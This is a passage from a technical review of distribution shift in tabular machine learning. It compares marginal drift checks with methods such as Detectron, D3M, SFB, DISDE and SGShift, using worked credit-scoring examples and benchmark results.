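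The third possibility is that the model has the right form and enough data. Suppose the true relation is a straight line, and a linear regression with one input is fitted to 100 training examples. The input has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, and its mean moves to 1 in the test data. Error in the estimated line then adds about 2% of the noise variance to the squared error on the training distribution and about 3% on the test distribution. The shift has a J of 1 but increases the squared error by only about 1% of the noise variance, and more data would reduce that increase.

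If the true relation is instead y = x² without noise, the best line for the training data is flat, at a height of 1. Its squared error is 2 on the training data and 7 on the test data, whereas a line fitted to the test data would have an error of 2. The same shift now greatly increases the prediction error, because a straight line can fit only part of the curve and the test data lie on a different part. J is 1 in both examples because it depends only on the inputs.

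### When features can be judged one at a time

The best theoretical support for looking at individual marginals comes from Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*. They study a model with a simple feature s and a complex feature c, where the expected label is a sum:

E[y|s, c] = f(s) + g(c).

"Simple" and "complex" refer to the range of functions the model allows. For example, f might have a handful of parameters while g can be any moderately smooth curve. The model is fitted by minimising the squared error on the training data, with no weights or other correction for the shift.

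The standard bound for covariate shift multiplies the model's excess error in training by ν_sc, the largest value of P_test/P_train over all combinations of s and c. (Excess error is what remains after subtracting the error of the best predictor.) Simchowitz and colleagues split the excess error into a part due to f and a part due to g. They show that

test excess ≤ 2 × [ν_sc × (training excess due to f) + ν_c × (total training excess)],

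where ν_c is the largest density ratio for the complex feature alone. The joint ratio now multiplies only the error in the simple part. Most of the proof goes into showing that this error is small, because the model learns f quickly even while it is still uncertain about g.

For example, suppose f has five parameters, the error in g shrinks as 1/√n, and there are 10,000 training examples with a noise variance of 1. Let the joint ratio be 10 and the ratio for the complex feature 1.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the standard bound is 0.105 and the new one is 0.018. If the complex feature had also shifted by a factor of 10, the new bound would be 0.107, no better than the standard one. As the sample grows, the terms with the joint ratio shrink faster than the others, so in the best case only the shift in the complex feature's marginal matters, even if the dependence between the two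 features has changed.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The expected label given both features is the same in training and test.
- The true relation is additive and within reach of the model, with normal noise of constant variance. This excludes interactions, such as a card that raises the risk only for new customers.
- If the model gets f slightly wrong, g can absorb the part of the error that c predicts. Simchowitz and colleagues call this conditional completeness. It holds, for instance, if the features are independent and g can include any constant, or if the features are jointly normal and both functions are linear.
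- All the functions are bounded.

The basic version also requires the density ratios to be finite, though the paper relaxes this later. Related work by Dong and Ma, which Simchowitz and colleagues cite, covers additive models when the marginals are identical in training and test but the joint distribution differs. It finds conditions under which the training error limits the test error.

These results support checking each feature's marginal for shift, but not applying the same cut-off to every feature. A shift in a yes/no input should harm prediction less than an equal shift in an input with a complicated effect. The bound also depends on the largest density ratio, which can be high for a rare flag even when J is below 0.1.

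Simchowitz and colleagues also tested the idea on neural networks, where the additive assumption does not hold. They measured a feature's complexity by how well models generalised on data without a shift. In synthetic tasks, image benchmarks and imitation learning, the networks were consistently more robust to shifts in the simpler features.

### Features that shift and still predict

In other settings, sorting features by their marginals selects the wrong ones. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) studies features whose marginals differ but whose relation to the label is the same everywhere. Its example is smoking as a predictor of lung cancer. The share of smokers differs between hospitals, but the risk from smoking stays the same.

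In one model of distribution shift, the inputs have an invariant part and a spurious part. The invariant part determines the label, up to noise, in the same way in every environment. The label affects the spurious part, but in a way that differs between environments. A classifier that relies on the spurious part can do well in training and fail in other environments.

In this model, the KL rule can misclassify both features. Suppose the label is y = x_inv + noise and x_spu = μy + more noise, with both noise variances equal to 1. In training, x_inv has variance 1 and μ is 1. In the test data, x_inv has variance 4 and μ is −0.63. Then x_spu is normal with mean 0 and variance 3 in both populations, so its J is zero, even though its correlation with the label goes from 0.82 to −0.82. For x_inv, J is 1.125, even though the relation y = x_inv + noise has not changed.

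| Inputs to the regression | Squared error in training | Squared error in test |
|---|---|---|
| Only x_spu, the "stable" feature | 0.67 | 10.5 |
| Both | 0.50 | 4.6 |
| Only x_inv, the "shifted" feature | 1.00 | 1.0 |

Dropping the shifted feature would give an analyst the worst of the three models. The correlation between the two inputs also changes sign, which is a warning visible in the unlabelled data, but a check of marginals would miss it.

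This paper and the previous one differ mainly in what they assume about the label given all the inputs. Simchowitz and colleagues assume that its expected value stays the same, in which case a change in the dependence between features can be harmless. Wong and colleagues let it change, because the link between the spurious features and the label can differ between environments. We cannot tell from unlabelled data which assumption is right.

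Wong and colleagues use labelled data from several training environments instead. They first weight the examples so that the invariant features have the same distribution in each pair of environments, and then look for a predictor with equal loss in every environment. Some earlier methods require equal losses without this weighting. They fail when the invariant features shift and some cases are harder than others, because even the correct predictor then has unequal losses, as the scorecard had when debts grew. Wong and colleagues prove that in a linear model with more environments than spurious features, and barring some degenerate cases, their regression gives the spurious features coefficients of zero. They also report better results than widely used alternatives on image benchmarks with this kind of shift. But a bank with one set of past applicants and one set of new, unlabelled ones has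 only one labelled environment.

### Learning without test labels

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) asked what would justify using a classifier on a new population without labels from it. They considered three assumptions: the input distributions are similar, some classifier of the chosen type has low error on both populations, and covariate shift holds. Covariate shift with only one of the other two is not enough. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), there are then distributions for which every learning method, with any amount of data, has at least a 50% chance of an error rate of 50% or more under some labelling.

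The survey illustrates this with inputs on a line. The training inputs lie at odd multiples of a small number ξ and all have the label 0, while the test inputs lie at even multiples and all have the label 1. No value occurs in both sets, so the covariate shift assumption holds trivially. The classifiers are thresholds, which give one label below a cut-off and the other above it. The theorem's measure of similarity compares the probability of each interval, and by that measure the distributions differ only by ξ. Yet the best classifier for the training data is wrong about nearly all the test data.

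This is consistent with the guarantee from Pinsker's inequality, which requires a small J between the true distributions. Here the true J is infinite, because the two sets of inputs share no values. But an analyst only has an estimate at some resolution. A ten-bin histogram would show almost no difference between the two sets, and a wide kernel would smooth the difference away.

Importance weighting cannot make up for missing labels either. Ben David and colleagues show that it can greatly improve the result on one task and ruin it on another that looks the same from the available data. An example adapted from the survey shows why. The training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Those between 0.85 and 0.95 have label 0, and the rest have label 1. The test inputs all lie above 0.95. The classifier must predict 1 below some threshold and 0 above it.

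Without weights, the best threshold is 0.85, which misclassifies 5% of the training data and all of the test data. Weighting the training examples above 0.95 moves the threshold to 1 and removes every test error. But if the relation has changed and the test inputs have the label 0, the unweighted classifier is right about all of them and the weighted one is wrong about all of them. The training data and the unlabelled test data are identical in the two cases, so we can't tell from them whether to use the weights.

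Unlabelled test data are still useful when the assumptions hold. The survey describes three points on a line, labelled 1, 0 and 1, and a classifier that can only split the line in two, so it has to get one point wrong. If the test population contains only the middle point and one of the ends, unlabelled data show which end is missing, and the classifier can misclassify that one without making errors on the test population. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, also describe settings where most of the examples can be unlabelled ones from the test population, so that only the usual number of labelled training examples is needed. But they prove that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

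### Input drift and accuracy in real data

These constructions show what can go wrong, but not how often. Two benchmarks from 2023 measured this on tabular data, and their results seem to conflict at first.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) compared 19 methods on 15 prediction tasks, each with a training population and a shifted test population. The drop in accuracy was correlated with the change in the label distribution (about 0.7), but not clearly related to the measured covariate shift or concept shift. In an exploratory analysis, the change in the inputs was correlated almost perfectly with the change in the models' predictions (0.99), so it was a good indicator that predictions would change but did not reliably indicate that they would become less accurate.

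In the other benchmark, WhyShift, Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, divided each loss of accuracy between changed inputs and a changed relation. (This is Jiashuo Liu, not the Liu of the sorting rule.) The method compares the two populations on inputs that are common in both. A loss that appears there must come from the relation, and the rest comes from the inputs. Among 169 pairs of populations where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points, 87% owed more than half of the loss to the changed relation. The paper's introduction gives a slightly lower figure of 80%. The seven settings it presents in detail vary a lot:

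| Task | Training and test populations | Accuracy lost (points) | Share due to changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mobility | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi trips | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health coverage | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage | 2010, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
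| Income | Mostly younger, mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues created the age shift on purpose. People up to about 25 made up 80% of the training data but only 20% of the test data, so a yes/no feature for that age group would have a J of 1.66. Accuracy fell by 11 points even though the relation between the features and the outcome stayed the same, so a large shift in a marginal can be harmful.

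The only natural shift over time also came mostly from the inputs. This matters for a bank comparing this year's applicants with last year's, because the 87% figure comes mainly from comparisons between places. One example is not enough to conclude that shifts over time are generally different. The 169 pairs were chosen for their large losses, so they cannot show how often a shift in the inputs leaves accuracy intact.

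The two benchmarks conflict less than they appear to, because TableShift correlates the size of each kind of shift with the loss of accuracy across tasks, while WhyShift divides up the loss within each task. A small change in the relation between inputs and label can cause most of the loss in one task, as it did with the extra enquiry, even if the size of such changes is not correlated with the loss across tasks. The label distribution also changes when either the inputs or the relation changes, so its correlation with the loss does not identify the cause.

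Liu and colleagues suggest that changed relations are common in tables because important variables are missing. For example, two states may differ in economic conditions that no column records, whereas a photograph usually contains most of what someone needs to label it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), which uses 7,650 shifts between places, gives the same explanation. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the latest revision of the WhyShift study, dated August 2025, covers eight datasets and 172 pairs of populations. It still finds that changed relations are the most common type of shift, and that methods designed to be robust do no better than ordinary ones.

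*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) took suicide-risk models trained for earlier years, tested them on patients from 2020, and compared each with a model trained for 2020. The comparison used AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With two of the training methods, eight-year-old models had lost more than 17% of their AUC. Models from a third method lost much less, mainly because they were weaker to begin with. All the models faced the same change in patients, so a measure of the change in inputs alone could not have predicted how much AUC each one lost.

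*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) increased a simulated drift in eight steps and drew 500 cases at each. Accuracy was 78.9% without drift, 80.3% halfway, 73.8% at the sixth step and 77.4% at the end. A straight line through the nine values falls by only 3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2, so samples of 500 are too small to establish the "consistent downward trend" the paper describes.

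Medical models also fail for reasons that may not appear in their inputs. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) recorded how several models performed in use, including one that predicts whether patients will attend their appointments, which did worse during severe weather. If the weather is not among its inputs, the patients' records could look normal on such a day even though their relation to attendance has changed. Noori and colleagues could see the decline because they logged outcomes along with inputs. Conversely, *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* starts from the observation that many data shifts do not noticeably reduce performance, so its per-feature test uses the change in the model's loss instead of the change in a marginal.

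## Choosing features by their effect on prediction

Several methods examine the effect of a shift on prediction more directly than a marginal divergence does. They differ mainly in the data they need. Some need only unlabelled test data, others labelled data from several populations, and others at least some test labels.

### Whether an equally good model could disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, call a covariate shift harmful if it may weaken a model's ability to generalise. Their test, Detectron, looks for other models that fit the training data equally well but give different predictions on the test inputs. If such models exist, the training data do not determine what the right predictions are. The test works as follows:

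1. Take the model in use, f, and train a second model of the same type to fit the training labels while disagreeing with f on as many test examples as possible.
2. Train further models to disagree with f on the test examples where the earlier ones still agree with it. Record the share of test examples on which at least one model disagrees.
3. Do the same with fresh examples from the training distribution.
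4. Raise an alarm if the share is significantly higher for the test examples.

Each disagreement counts for 1/(m + 1) of a training example, where m is the number of test examples. With ten test examples, disagreeing on all ten counts for less than one training example, so fitting the training data takes priority. Ginsberg and colleagues report that Detectron outperformed earlier tests on images and tables, particularly with samples as small as ten.

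Detectron can detect changes that marginals miss. In a variant of the earlier two-feature example, x1 and x2 always agree in training but agree in only 10% of test cases. A model that predicts from x1 and one that predicts from x2 do equally well in training but disagree on 90% of test cases. Detectron should therefore raise an alarm, even though each feature is "yes" half the time in both populations. It would raise the same alarm if the model in use relied on x2, the feature that determines the label. An alarm means that models can fit the training data equally well and still disagree on the new cases, so the predictions of the model in use may still be right.

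Detectron also assumes that P(y|x) has not changed. Like any test without labels, it cannot detect a reversal such as the card feature's.

The formal guarantee is narrower than the name of the test suggests. If nothing has shifted, a second model disagrees with f more often on n unseen test examples than on n unseen training examples with a probability of at most

½ [1 − C(2n, n)/4ⁿ],

where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. For n = 10 this is 41%. A higher probability proves that the inputs have shifted, but not that accuracy has fallen. The theorem also requires test examples that played no part in training the second model. To save data, Detectron trains and measures on the same ones.

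With more than two classes, the disagreeing models may disagree too little. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) studies the losses that train them. Detectron's loss spreads the reward for disagreeing evenly over the classes f did not choose. Suppose that at some input the reward for agreeing with f is a and the total reward for disagreeing is b. Disagreeing is better whenever b exceeds a, but with five classes each alternative gets only b/4, so the fitted model disagrees only if b is more than four times a. The problem disappears with two classes. The paper tests a replacement loss on heart-disease patients in five severity classes, with 10, 20 or 50 test patients at a time.

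Detectron needs the training data every time it runs, which privacy rules may forbid. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, avoid this with a method called D3M. They train a neural network with a probability distribution over the weights of its last layer, so they can draw many slightly different classifiers from it. For each of many samples of held-out training inputs, they record the highest rate at which any of these classifiers disagrees with the average prediction. After deployment, D3M calculates the same rate for a batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if it exceeds, say, 95% of the recorded rates, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 5% when there is no shift. Under further assumptions about the shift and the labels, Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M detects shifts that lower accuracy and ignores those that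 do not.

The drawn classifiers tend to agree because they differ only in the last layer. Nguyen and colleagues therefore draw each predicted label at random from the classifier's probabilities, so the disagreement rate partly measures how uncertain the predictions are. In the earlier example, an accurate scorecard's predictions became less certain when debts grew, so D3M could raise an alarm even though retraining would not help.

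*Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (Saragih, Cao and Balaji, 2025) uses a model to generate neural network weights and applies this to the same problem. It reports better detection than the closest comparable method. All these tests evaluate the whole model, so an alarm does not identify a feature to drop.

### Removing only features that cannot matter

*Safe Distributionally Robust Feature Selection under Covariate Shift* (Hanada, Akahane and colleagues, 2026) starts with a manufacturer that has to decide which sensors to build into a device before knowing where customers will use it. Each customer will later refit a model to local conditions, so the manufacturer wants to leave out only the sensors that no customer's model would use.

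Their method needs no test data. The developer has labelled training data and chooses a number δ between 0 and 1. A possible shift is then any set of weights on the training examples that average 1 and lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. For each shift, the customer's model minimises

Σ w_i × loss_i + λ Σ |b_j|,

where w_i is the weight of example i and b_j the coefficient of feature j. The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. For squared loss, a coefficient is zero whenever the weighted sum of the feature's values times the model's errors, multiplied by two, stays below λ in absolute value. Hanada and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this quantity over all permitted weights. If the limit is below λ, the feature has a zero coefficient in every refitted model, and the manufacturer can remove it.

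Unlike the marginal rule, which penalizes features for shifting, this method keeps any feature that some customer's model might need, even if the feature has shifted. It can also remove a feature that has not shifted, if that feature adds nothing to the prediction.

The guarantee is exact, but the experiments cover only very small shifts. On 16 datasets, the largest δ was about 1/n, where n is the number of examples. For a dataset of 1,000 examples, the density ratio could therefore vary only between 0.999 and 1.001. Even for the smallest dataset, with 62 examples, J could not exceed 0.0003. By comparison, a balanced yes/no feature needs a δ of 0.31 to reach a J of 0.1.

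Features are much harder to remove when the allowed range of shift is larger. For small δ, the safety margin in the limit typically grows with the square root of δ, so it widens quickly once the developer allows any shift. In the experiments, fewer features could be removed as δ grew.

Hanada and colleagues did not measure accuracy, because removing a feature with a zero coefficient leaves the predictions unchanged. For this type of model, the smaller set of features is therefore as good as the full set, though both may predict badly after a shift.

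### Learning from several training environments

Labelled data from several populations, or environments, can show whether a feature's relation to the label stays the same across them. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) call a feature stable if P(y|feature) is the same in every environment, even if the feature's marginal distribution changes. They write x_S for stable features and x_U for unstable ones.

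Many earlier methods discard x_U. Stable Feature Boosting (SFB) instead relearns how to use it in the test population, without any test labels:

1. Train a predictor on x_S in the labelled environments, and calibrate it so that its probabilities match observed frequencies.
2. Apply it to the unlabelled test cases and use its probabilities as provisional labels, ŷ.
3. Fit a second predictor that predicts ŷ from x_U.
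4. Correct the second predictor for errors in the provisional labels.
5. Add the log-odds of the two predictors and subtract the log-odds of the label's overall frequency.

For a yes/no label, the correction in step 4 is

P(y=1|x_U) = [P(ŷ=1|x_U) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1),

where ε₀ and ε₁ are the accuracies of the provisional labels when the true label is 0 and 1. SFB estimates both from the probabilities in step 2.

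In one of their synthetic datasets, for example, the label is "yes" half the time, and x_S agrees with it in 75% of cases in every environment. x_U agrees with it in 95% and 70% of cases in the two training environments, but in only 10% of test cases. Both features are "yes" half the time in all of them, so J is zero for both.

The provisional labels have ε₀ = ε₁ = 0.625. These labels average 40% among test cases where x_U is "yes", and the correction gives (0.40 + 0.625 − 1)/0.25 = 10%, the true figure. If both features are "yes", the combined probability of a "yes" label is 25%, because x_U is now strong evidence for "no". Learning from provisional labels takes more data, however. Based on the variance of the corrected estimate, about nine unlabelled cases provide as much information as one labelled case here.

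With enough unlabelled data, SFB converges to the best classifier for the test population under three main conditions. The relation between x_S and the label must be stable, x_S must carry some information about the label, and x_S and x_U must be independent given the label.

The correction can be badly wrong when the independence condition fails. If x_U is a copy of x_S, for example, the provisional labels average 75% where x_U is "yes", and the correction raises this to 150%, which the algorithm caps at 100%. The true probability is still 75%. SFB penalises such overlap, but only in the training environments. It nevertheless reached 88.6% accuracy on a synthetic dataset that violates the condition, compared with 74.9% before it adapted to the test population.

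The table gives test accuracy in per cent. ColorMNIST consists of digits whose colour predicts the label in training and mostly predicts the opposite label in the test data. The other four rows come from PACS, a set of pictures in four styles, and each row uses a different style as the test population.

| Test data | Ordinary training, all features | SFB, stable predictor only | SFB, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
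| Synthetic example | 9.9 | 74.7 | 89.2 |
| ColorMNIST | 27.9 | 70.6 | 88.1 |
| Photographs | 93.0 | 93.7 | 95.8 |
| Art paintings | 79.3 | 78.1 | 80.4 |
| Cartoons | 74.3 | 73.7 | 76.6 |
| Sketches | 65.4 | 69.7 | 71.8 |

The gains are very large on datasets built to contain a reversal and small on the real images. On a set of medical images, Eastwood and colleagues found that all the methods performed similarly once properly tuned.

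Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, also use several environments but choose a fixed subset of features. They give each candidate subset a score,

mean loss across environments + λ × variance of the loss across environments,

and look for subsets with low scores. The number of subsets is too large for an exhaustive search. They therefore assemble a pool of candidates from simpler selection methods, favouring features whose relation to the label looks invariant, and train a diffusion model on the pool to learn which features tend to occur together. They then draw many subsets, guided by both the diffusion model and the score, and keep the features that appear most often.

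The method had the best result on all 12 datasets. On German credit data its F1 score was 0.725, compared with 0.712 for the best alternative, and on Taiwanese credit-card data the scores were 0.762 and 0.748. Two gains were far larger than the rest. F1 rose from 0.848 to 0.985 on the Ionosphere radar data and from 0.835 to 0.984 on sensor data about physical activity, even though every method used the same simple kind of classifier.

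Malarkkan and colleagues created the environments themselves, by splitting the data or transforming groups of features, so the results provide little evidence about natural shifts. They give no guarantee that the sampling finds the best subset. The variance term can also penalize a correct model if some environments contain harder cases, as when debts grew.

### Explaining a loss of accuracy with test labels

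Once some test labels are available, an analyst can measure how much accuracy has fallen and ask why. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide the loss between changed inputs and a changed relation, much as the WhyShift benchmark does. Their method, DISDE, compares the relation in the two populations on a shared distribution of inputs, with density

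s(x) ∝ P_train(x) P_test(x) / [P_train(x) + P_test(x)],

which is high only where both populations have many cases. The change in loss then has three parts:

- the change from training inputs to shared inputs, with the training relation
- the change from the training relation to the test relation, on the shared inputs
- the change from shared inputs to test inputs, with the test relation

DISDE estimates these by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. It weights each training example by the classifier's probability that the example came from the test data, and each test example by the probability that it came from the training data, after adjusting for unequal sample sizes. These weights cannot become extreme the way a raw density ratio can.

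Suppose a scorecard predicts repayment for everyone. In training, half of the applicants hold a card with another provider, and 17% of card holders and 3% of the others default. In the test data, 80% hold a card, and the default rate has risen to 27% among card holders but is still 3% among the others. The error rate rises from 10% to 22.2%. Card holders make up 68% of the shared distribution, and the three parts of the increase are 2.6, 6.8 and 2.8 percentage points. The second part, which comes from the changed relation between card holding and default, is a little over half of the increase.

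Cai and colleagues used DISDE on a model that predicts employment. The model was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they had trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. Most of the drop came from a change in how the inputs relate to employment, because they had deliberately left out education, which differs between the states. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or younger. Using DISDE, they attributed its drop in accuracy to inputs that were rare or absent in training, and collecting data on older people raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

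DISDE also provides evidence that matching the marginals of features can fail to preserve their relation to the label. DANN makes these distributions similar by training a neural network to produce features that are hard to tell apart between training and test data. On satellite images, this reduced the part of the loss due to shifted features but increased the part due to a changed relation between the features and the label. DANN was no more accurate on the test data than ordinary training.

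The division depends on how the analyst defines the shared distribution, although Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions changed little under other definitions. It also requires enough overlap between the training and test data for a meaningful comparison. An analyst can apply DISDE to one feature or a group of features instead of all the inputs, but the "changed relation" part then also includes changes in the other features.

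SGShift, a method by Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, identifies the features involved in a changed relation. It keeps the old model's score h(x), such as its predicted log-odds, and fits a correction to labelled test data:

new score = h(x) + Σ δ_j x_j.

An L1 penalty sets most of the δ_j to zero. If δ_j is nonzero, the relation between feature j and the label appears to have changed. Only the correction has to be sparse, so the old model can be arbitrarily complex.

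The penalty alone can select features by chance, so one version of SGShift adds "knockoffs", artificial copies of the features that preserve the dependence between them but carry no extra information about the label. The method selects a feature only if it contributes clearly more to the correction than its copy. This keeps the false discovery rate below a chosen level if the copies are valid, which requires a good model of how the features depend on each other.

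Lyu and colleagues tested SGShift on three medical datasets after changing how known features relate to the label. When they changed a few features, the knockoff version ranked changed features above unchanged ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.99, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 for the best alternative in each setting. On one dataset, at a false positive rate of 5%, it found more than half of the changed features from 100 labelled test cases and over 85% from 500.

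Lyu and colleagues also examined 87 pairs of US states where a model of income did worse in the second state. In every pair, a correction using fewer than half of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance, and many needed fewer than 5%. On the medical datasets with natural shifts, importance weighting recovered at most 15% of the loss. They suspect that the samples were too small for this method, so the comparison does not rule out a larger contribution from the inputs.

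SGShift and the marginal rule can each miss a shift that the other detects. When the card feature reverses its relation to default, J is zero, but SGShift needs a large correction for that feature. When a new provider adds one enquiry to every record, J is infinite. Each enquiry raised the log-odds of default by roughly 0.35 in that example, so the right correction is to lower everyone's log-odds by about 0.35, and a constant correction does not identify enquiries as the shifted feature.

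### Does leaving features out help?

Methods that discard unstable features assume that a model does better in a new population without them. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested a prominent version of this idea, that models should rely on the causes of the label because causal relations are the most likely to persist.

They used 16 prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and classified the features by hand based on published research. For diabetes, 4 of the 25 features, such as education and former smoking, were clearly causal. A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" features included obesity and diet. Conditions that diabetes makes more likely, such as high blood pressure, belonged to neither group.

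In all 16 tasks, models using all the features had the highest accuracy in both the training population and the new one, within the margin of error. Their accuracy also fell no more between populations than that of the causal models, and in 7 tasks it fell significantly less. The only clear exception was a hospital-mortality task, where the causal model's accuracy fell less because it simply predicted the more common label. Special methods for learning causal relations did not beat ordinary models restricted to the arguably causal features.

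The strictly causal lists were often very short, with only 5 of 7,491 features in two hospital tasks. In 7 tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the more common label. Lack of information therefore explains part of the result. The wider lists did better than the short ones, but no better than using all the features.

In a check that bears more directly on sorting by marginals, Nastl and Hardt drew 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none did significantly better than the full set in the new population. The few exceptions were all in one task, predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, and all left out the skill that the question tests, which is clearly a cause of the answer. The evidence is strong for the smallest task, whose 7 features have only 127 possible subsets, but weak for the tasks with thousands of features, where a good rule might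 still find a better subset.

An unstable feature can still be useful. If a feature agrees with a balanced yes/no label in 90% of training cases, predicting from it is still more accurate than guessing when the agreement falls to 51%. Under log loss, a model that keeps predicting with 90% confidence does better than a uniform prediction as long as the agreement stays above 73%. If the model has nothing better to use, dropping the feature helps only when its relation to the label becomes much weaker or reverses.

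Nastl and Hardt do not dispute the theory that causal features give the best protection when other features can change without limit. In their simulations, causal features did best only when the shift was strong. They name two medical tasks and some image datasets where causal methods may help. SFB's results fit this pattern. Ignoring the colour of the digits raised accuracy by 43 points, but the stable predictor clearly beat ordinary training on only one of the four picture styles. The earlier gains from dropping shifted features also came from photographs and MRI scans.

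Malarkkan and colleagues (2026) compare their method only with other ways of choosing the same number of features. Without a comparison to a model that uses all the features, we cannot tell whether selection helped on their tabular data. For ordinary tabular data, it therefore makes sense to keep every working feature unless labelled data show that dropping one helps.

### When to check the marginals first

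A feature may also have stopped working for a mundane reason. If a failed import fills a column with a code that never occurred in training, J is infinite. If a system starts to record the amount outstanding in cents instead of euros, the logarithm of the amount rises by 4.6, and J is 21 if that logarithm has a standard deviation of 1. If the bank adds an app, a new value appears in the application-method column. A marginal check detects all three changes without labels and shows which column to inspect. The check should therefore come before the more elaborate methods, several of which would give confusing results on such data.

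| Method | Data needed besides labelled training data | What it establishes | Why check the marginals first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron | Unlabelled test data, from about ten cases | The inputs have shifted, possibly to where equally good models disagree | An alarm does not identify a broken column |
| D3M | Held-out inputs for calibration, then unlabelled test data | A controlled false-alarm rate, and detection of harmful shifts under further assumptions | An alarm does not identify a broken column |
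| Safe feature selection | A chosen range of density ratios | Removed features have zero coefficients in every refitted model | One feature's ratio outside the range shows that the guarantee does not apply |
| SFB | Several labelled environments and unlabelled test data | The best classifier in the limit, if its conditions hold | The stable predictor may be unreliable on values it never saw |
| Causally guided selection | Several labelled environments | No formal guarantee, only results on past datasets | Changed units in one environment can look like an unstable relation |
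| DISDE | Labelled test data | How much of a loss comes from the inputs and how much from the relation | Missing support leaves few common inputs to compare |
| SGShift with knockoffs | A few hundred labelled test cases | A limit on the expected share of wrongly selected features, if the knockoffs are valid | A changed measurement can require a correction that points to no feature |
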